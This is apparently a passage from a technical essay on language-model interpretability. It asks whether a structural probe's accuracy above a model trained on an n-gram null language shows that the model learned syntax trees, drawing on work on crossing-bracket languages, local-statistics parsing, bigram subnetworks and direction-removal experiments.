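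The other two results concerned inner states. A published study had found a direction in the activations of 25 models that separated descriptions of pain from control sentences. Barenholtz measured the separation as the probability that a random pain sentence scores higher than a random control, where guessing gives 0.5. The word vectors scored 0.85 to 0.88 and the language models 0.91 to 1.00. When the controls described intensely positive experiences, the word vectors scored only 0.66 to 0.71, while every language model still separated them from the pain sentences.

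The emotion study used stories that never name the emotion they describe, but this does not rule out an explanation based on vocabulary. One story describes a desperate man who faces arrest after losing his job and his wife. Words like "arrest" and "job" often occur near "desperate" in other texts. On similar stories about twelve emotions, averaging word vectors identified the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing.

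Barenholtz separately examined what a model's advantage over this baseline consists of. Using only each place's country and predicting the country's average position gave an R² of 0.96 to 0.97, higher than Llama 2's. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama 2 and 0.06 for GloVe. Llama 2 therefore contains some finer geography, but most of its lead comes from placing names in the right country, which better word associations could also do.

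A stricter test would use items whose word associations conflict with the facts, such as Paris, Texas, a town whose name is strongly associated with France.

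## Does excess accuracy show that the model learned structure?

Suppose again that a probe scores 80 on a model trained on English and 62 on a model trained on an n-gram null. To conclude from the 18-point excess that the English model learned syntax trees, a researcher has to assume three things:

1. The null language shares every statistic that could raise the score without tree structure.
2. The null language has no tree structure, and a model could not work out the trees from what it does have.
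3. Both models learned their own language equally well.

If all three are true, only tree structure can explain the excess. For an n-gram null of English, each is false to some degree. Some of the resulting errors make the excess too large and others make it too small.

### Long links without nesting

An n-gram null lacks both nesting and long-range dependence, since the dependence between two words in a Markov chain fades exponentially with distance. The excess accuracy could therefore come from learning long-range dependence alone. A model trained on English might learn that "or" often follows "either" several words later, and that "farmer" and "sold" tend to occur in the same sentence, without learning how phrases nest. It would then beat the null-trained model mainly on the longer edges, as would a model that had learned trees.

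A second null language with long links but no nesting can separate the two explanations. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky's CROSS, for example, keeps the link distances of their nested language, NEST, but lets pairs of brackets cross. At each step, the program that generates NEST either opens a new bracket, with a probability of 0.49, or closes the one it opened last, with a probability of 0.51. With three types of bracket (the experiment had 250), a NEST string might be "( [ { } ] )" and a CROSS string "( [ { ) ] }". After "( [ {", the next closing bracket must be "}" in NEST but can be any of the three in CROSS, where a model can only estimate their probabilities from how long each has been open.

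For English, a researcher could take linked pairs of words from a treebank, such as "farmer" and "sold", together with their distances, and interleave the pairs in a long text. Each word would have one partner at a realistic distance, but the text would contain no trees, because no chain of links would join more than two words. Verbs would be too frequent, since a verb with three dependents belongs to at least three pairs, so the researcher would have to weight the pairs to correct this. The text would also lose the bigrams of English. It would therefore complement the n-gram null, but neither would control for a model that combines short sequences with distant associations.

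If a model trained on the crossing text scored 71, the excess over the stronger baseline would be 9 points instead of 18. The real figure is unknown because Papadimitriou and Jurafsky didn't train probes. They trained models on each artificial language, then on Wikipedia in English, Japanese and Basque, and measured perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

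In all three languages, the models that started with CROSS did better than those that started with NEST. Both groups did better than models that started with random tokens or with REP, a language in which each run of ten random tokens immediately repeats. When just 1% of the opening brackets in NEST followed the CROSS rule, perplexity fell by an average of 5 points, and at 10% it fell by 9.

Perplexity is a coarse measure, and a model can be well prepared to learn English without representing English trees. Still, training on long links without nesting prepared models for real text better than training on nesting did, so an excess over an n-gram null alone is weak evidence for nesting in particular.

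### Learning to parse from short sequences

A null language without trees would still be a poor control if its short sequences were enough for a model to reconstruct the original language's trees. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) may seem to show that they are enough. Its artificial grammars have v possible symbols at each level. Each hidden symbol can expand into any of m₂ pairs or m₃ triples of symbols at the next level, and no two symbols share a pair or a triple. After L levels, the result is a sentence.

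The varying lengths make parsing difficult. If "a b" is a valid pair and "a b c" is a valid triple, then "a b c" in a sentence could be one phrase, or it could be the phrase "a b" followed by the start of another. The learner sees only sentences and their root symbols, never the trees, and has to predict the root of a new sentence. Parley and colleagues propose an algorithm that finds the grammar from the bottom up:

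1. For every pair of neighbouring tokens, measure how its occurrence covaries with each possible root. This gives each pair a list of v numbers.
2. Group the pairs whose lists are proportional to each other. A pair is evidence about the root only through the hidden symbol above it, so pairs from the same symbol have proportional lists. With a large vocabulary, pairs that never form a phrase have lists close to zero.
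3. Do the same for triples, after subtracting the contribution of the pairs inside them.
4. Use these groups to mark where each hidden symbol could occur in the sentences, then repeat the procedure one level up.

An invented example with three possible roots shows how the grouping works:

| Pair | Covariance with root 1 | With root 2 | With root 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a b | 0.06 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
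| c d | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| e f | −0.02 | 0.05 | −0.03 |

Every number for "c d" is half the number for "a b", so the algorithm gives them the same parent. The pair "e f" has a different pattern and gets a different parent.

Some marks in the last step will be wrong, because a sequence can look like a phrase by accident. These errors come from many unrelated contexts and largely cancel out when the vocabulary is large. The number of sentences the algorithm needs grows in proportion to

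v × m₂^(L−1) × m₃ × 8^(L−1)

since pairs and triples are equally likely. If the vocabulary of a three-level grammar doubles while the share of valid pairs and triples stays the same, the algorithm needs 32 times as many sentences. Parley and colleagues trained convolutional networks and transformers on such grammars and found that their data requirements grew with the vocabulary as the formula predicts. This suggests that the networks learn in a similar way, although there is no proof that ordinary training carries out these steps.

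The algorithm depends on the covariance between the root, which is a property of the whole sentence, and local pairs and triples, so the result does not mean that n-gram frequencies determine the tree. A next-token model has no root label, so Parley and colleagues expect it to rely instead on correlations between the last token and pairs or triples farther back in the sentence. A trigram null keeps the frequency of every triple but largely destroys those correlations. The mechanism therefore explains how a model could learn trees from the target language using statistics that the null largely lacks. The extension to next-token prediction is untested, and these grammars have no recursive rules, so no phrase can contain a smaller phrase of the same type.

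The objection does apply to short phrases. A trigram null of English preserves the frequency of "the old farmer", so a model trained on it could learn that "the" and "old" both belong with the noun, which is a small piece of real structure. This raises the baseline, as leaked word order does in shuffled corpora, so a small excess does not show that the model has not learned tree structure.

### Two languages, two learning problems

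A null language can be easier or harder to learn than the target, which would change the excess even if neither model had learned any trees. Svete and colleagues found that the difficulty depends heavily on the matching order. The table gives the divergence between random n-gram models with 256 symbols and the models trained on their output (lower is better). In these n-gram models, similar histories have similar continuations.

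| Order n | Best counting method | Transformer | Neural network that reads only n−1 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 67.6 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| 12 | 89.9 | 34.0 | 11.2 |

The transformers beat counting at the higher orders, but their error grew sixfold between n = 4 and n = 12. The network with a fixed window did best throughout, which suggests that the transformers had trouble learning which tokens to ignore. A transformer trained on a high-order null language might likewise learn it poorly, which would inflate the excess accuracy. The training sets here had only 50,000 strings, so a full-sized null corpus should reduce the problem.

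However, they also found that n-gram models with higher entropy were slightly easier for transformers to learn. A null language might therefore be easier to learn than its target, because it has a higher entropy rate. But the effect was weak, and the comparison did not include natural language.

The lowest achievable loss is known for a generated null language but not for English, so "equally well" has no exact meaning when the target is English. When the target is also artificial, both minimums are known, and a researcher can compare how far each model's loss is from its minimum.

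Even two models that learned their languages perfectly would need different information to predict the next token. In a bigram language, that token depends only on the current one, so a left-to-right model has no reason to use earlier words. But a structural probe depends on context, and adding even an untrained layer to ELMo's bare word vectors more than doubled the probe's score. If training on a bigram null taught a model to suppress context, its probe score could fall below that of an untrained model, and the excess accuracy would partly measure the lost context.

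A researcher can guard against this by also probing an untrained model and using whichever baseline is higher. They can also train both models to fill in blanks, since the words on both sides of a blank help predict the missing word even in a bigram language. Raising the matching order also helps, because more context then improves the model's predictions.

The subtraction also needs care, because Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, provide evidence against treating the 18 points as the contribution of a separate tree component added to a store of short-range statistics worth 62. They kept each trained model's embeddings and normalisation, and searched its other parameters for small subsets that reproduce bigram predictions when the rest are set to zero. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of these other parameters were enough for a correlation of 0.959 with true bigram surprisal, a measure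 of how improbable each next token was. The full model's surprisals had a correlation of only 0.632 with the bigram values, so it had clearly learned more than bigram statistics.

Removing a bigram subnetwork drastically worsened the model's predictions, which suggests that more complex abilities build on short-range statistics. These subnetworks also persisted long after the full model's predictions had moved away from bigrams, although late in training it took more parameters to reach the same correlation. Chang and Bergen also found weaker bigram subnetworks in randomly initialised models, so the search itself may contribute something, as probe training can. The comparison of 80 with 62 is still valid as a difference between two trained models, but not as a measure of the size of one part of a model.

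### Is a tree more than a statistic?

If a researcher solved all these problems, the excess would show that the model had learned something beyond the matched statistics, but it is unclear why that should count as structure rather than more statistics. A model trained only on text can learn only the regularities of that text. In the toy language with the sentences "a x a" and "b x b", the agreement between the first and last letters looks like hidden structure if we count only bigrams, but trigram counts capture it directly.

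This is close to an old dispute about how children learn language. Chomsky argued from the "poverty of the stimulus" that examples alone do not contain enough information to learn a grammar, so part of it must be innate. The distributional view is that the statistics of the input are enough to deduce the structure. Someone who takes that view sees "structure or statistics" as a false choice and would use a null language to find out which statistics the model needed. Excess accuracy over a trigram null then means that the model learned something that involves more than three consecutive tokens.

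Research on artificial grammars gives the distributional view some support. Parley and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers chose a grammar's rules to remove the correlations between tokens and the task. The grammar still had tree structure, but it became virtually impossible to learn, which suggests that structure doesn't help the learner if it leaves no usable trace in the statistics.

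A model might store a separate prediction for every context, or it might reduce each context to a few hidden variables, such as which phrases are open and their types, and predict from those. Both kinds of model could make the same predictions on familiar text, but only the second would correctly handle a new context that leads to familiar values of those variables. This is a reason to say that a model has learned structure if it computes such variables, even though it learned to do so from statistics.

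The closest evidence comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2023). They trained transformers from scratch on sentences from artificial grammars with seven levels. In the hardest grammar, every level below the root has only three symbols, and each symbol just below the root produces 32 to 243 tokens. No model could memorise all the strings such a symbol can produce, but the symbol itself has only three possible values.

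They then trained a linear probe to predict, for each token, the hidden symbol above it at every level. The probe could combine activations from different positions, with weights that depended only on the positions, not on the words. The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent on the hardest grammar. GPT-2 predicts the next token, DeBERTa fills in blanks, and the last column is for GPT-2 with random weights.

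| Level of the hidden symbol | GPT-2 | DeBERTa | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (just above the tokens) | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| 5 | 97.6 | 99.6 | 49.9 |
| 4 | 94.3 | 96.3 | 44.6 |
| 3 | 88.4 | 84.0 | 59.1 |
| 2 (just below the root) | 85.9 | 77.5 | 68.6 |

In the models that predict the next token, the activations at or next to the last token of a phrase were almost enough to identify its hidden symbol. The last token of a phrase also tended to attend to the last tokens of the nearest neighbouring phrases, even after Allen-Zhu and Li corrected for distance. Dynamic programming, the textbook method for parsing such grammars, likewise stores a result for each phrase and combines neighbouring phrases into larger ones, and Allen-Zhu and Li take this as evidence that the transformers do something similar. Given the first 50 tokens of a new sentence, the models could also complete it correctly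 most of the time. A table of memorised contexts could not do this, because these openings almost certainly never occurred in training.

The baseline here is an untrained model, so the comparison does not show how much of the trained model's advantage comes from short sequences. At level 6, where each symbol produces only two or three tokens, a model trained on n-gram text from the same grammar might also score close to 100. At level 2, where a symbol covers at least 32 tokens, training on low-order n-gram text should help much less. An excess over this null that grew towards the root would fit the compact-state view better than a single overall number could, although the untrained model's high score at level 2 leaves less room for an excess there.

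### The sentence already contains the tree

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* raises a more basic problem. Let S be a sentence, T its tree and H the model's activations for the sentence. The mutual information I(T; S) is the average number of bits that the sentence reveals about the tree. The model computes H from S, and no computation can add information about T that S did not already contain. This is the data-processing inequality:

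I(T; H) ≤ I(T; S)

If the sentence can be recovered from the activations, the same rule also applies in the other direction, so the activations hold exactly as much information about the tree as the sentence does. The paper describes this assumption as very mild.

The argument also applies to a null-trained model, and even to an untrained one. If these models preserve the five words of "the cat chased a mouse" in order, they all contain the information needed to recover its tree. The 18-point gap therefore cannot come from a difference in how much information the models contain. A sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data could in principle reach the same score on every model. This is roughly what happened when Sinha and colleagues replaced their linear probe with a strong parser.

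Activations can still hold more information than a single word's vector, because one word does not determine the rest of the sentence. In one of the paper's tasks, BERT outperformed such a word-level control by at most 12%.

The null-language comparison is best defended as a claim about form rather than information. Training on English made the trees easier to recover with a linear map than training on null text did. This matters because each layer of a transformer begins by applying linear maps to the activations it receives, so information that a linear probe can extract is also easy for the rest of the model to use. The paper calls for a more formal definition of "ease of extraction". Without one, the excess accuracy depends on the chosen probe, so researchers should report it for a specific type and size of probe.

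### Readable trees and working trees

A model may not use information even when it is easy to use. Agarwal and colleagues found that probe scores did not predict overall accuracy on the BLiMP sentence pairs across 32 models. When they looked at 13 grammatical phenomena separately, the structural probe's score significantly predicted accuracy on only one, the agreement of words like "herself" with the noun they refer to, where it explained about 27% of the variation between models.

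That exception may be a coincidence. Their control probe for GloVe distances, which should not depend on syntax, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement, where a tree should help most, had a slightly negative and non-significant relationship with the structural probe's results.

In four difficult tests, they also checked, sentence by sentence, whether the probe recovered the one edge that mattered, such as the link between subject and verb, and whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence. In three of the tests, the two outcomes matched in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models. Two unrelated coin tosses would match half the time. Only eight of the 67 sets of sentence pairs had at least five models whose trees were significantly more accurate for the pairs they got right than for the pairs they got wrong.

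These results are correlations across very different models, and differences in architecture and training data could hide a real relationship. They also use raw probe scores, which come partly from words, positions and short sequences, and that part may vary between models for reasons unrelated to grammar. Excess accuracy might predict behaviour better, which would be a good reason to use null languages, but testing this would require a null-trained counterpart for each of the 32 models.

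A more direct approach is to remove the information that the probe uses and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Dawes, Sharma and colleagues did this for trees in reasoning tasks in *H-Probes* (2026). Their prompts contained a drawing of a small tree with numbered nodes, and the model had to give the shortest path from one node to another. The researchers trained probes for distance and depth on the activations for the nodes in the model's answer. Together, these probes used six directions in activation space. The researchers then removed everything along those directions at one layer and had the model answer again.

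In a model with 14 billion parameters, this lowered accuracy about as much as removing the six directions in which the activations varied most during the model's reasoning. Removing the six directions that varied most among the node tokens lowered it slightly more. Finding those directions takes no knowledge of the tree, so the experiment shows that the probe's directions matter to the task but not that they matter because they encode hierarchy.

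Dawes and colleagues repeated the test on school mathematics problems, where the hierarchy was the dependencies between reasoning steps. Removing the distance probe's directions lowered a reasoning model's accuracy by 5.49 points on problems it had previously solved, compared with 2.75 points for random directions. In a chat model, the losses were 33.77 and 6.23 points. The chat model's larger loss does not necessarily mean that it represented the dependencies better, since removing random directions also hurt it more.

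The results were mixed on a third task, which asked for the common ancestor of two nodes. The model originally answered 33 of 82 questions correctly. After the removal, 17 of those answers were still correct, compared with 24 after random removal. But 16 of the originally wrong answers became correct, so total accuracy did not change and would not have revealed the effect on its own. Counting only the originally correct answers would have overestimated the harm.

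None of these trees was the grammatical tree of a sentence. Removing directions also removes any other information encoded in them, as Dawes and colleagues acknowledge. This is a serious problem for syntax, because the directions a structural probe uses probably also carry information about parts of speech and neighbouring words. A null-trained model can help with this problem too.

The researcher would remove the probe's directions from an English-trained model, then test its subject-verb agreement on sentences like "the senators are tired" and "the senators that the aide knows are tired". If the directions mainly encode trees, accuracy should fall much more on the second sentence, where the verb is far from its subject. Accuracy on the first should fall at least as much if they mainly encode short-range information. The researcher would then repeat the removal in the null-trained model,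 testing adjacent subjects and verbs that it handles well, to measure how much accuracy falls when the probe's directions carry only short-range statistics.
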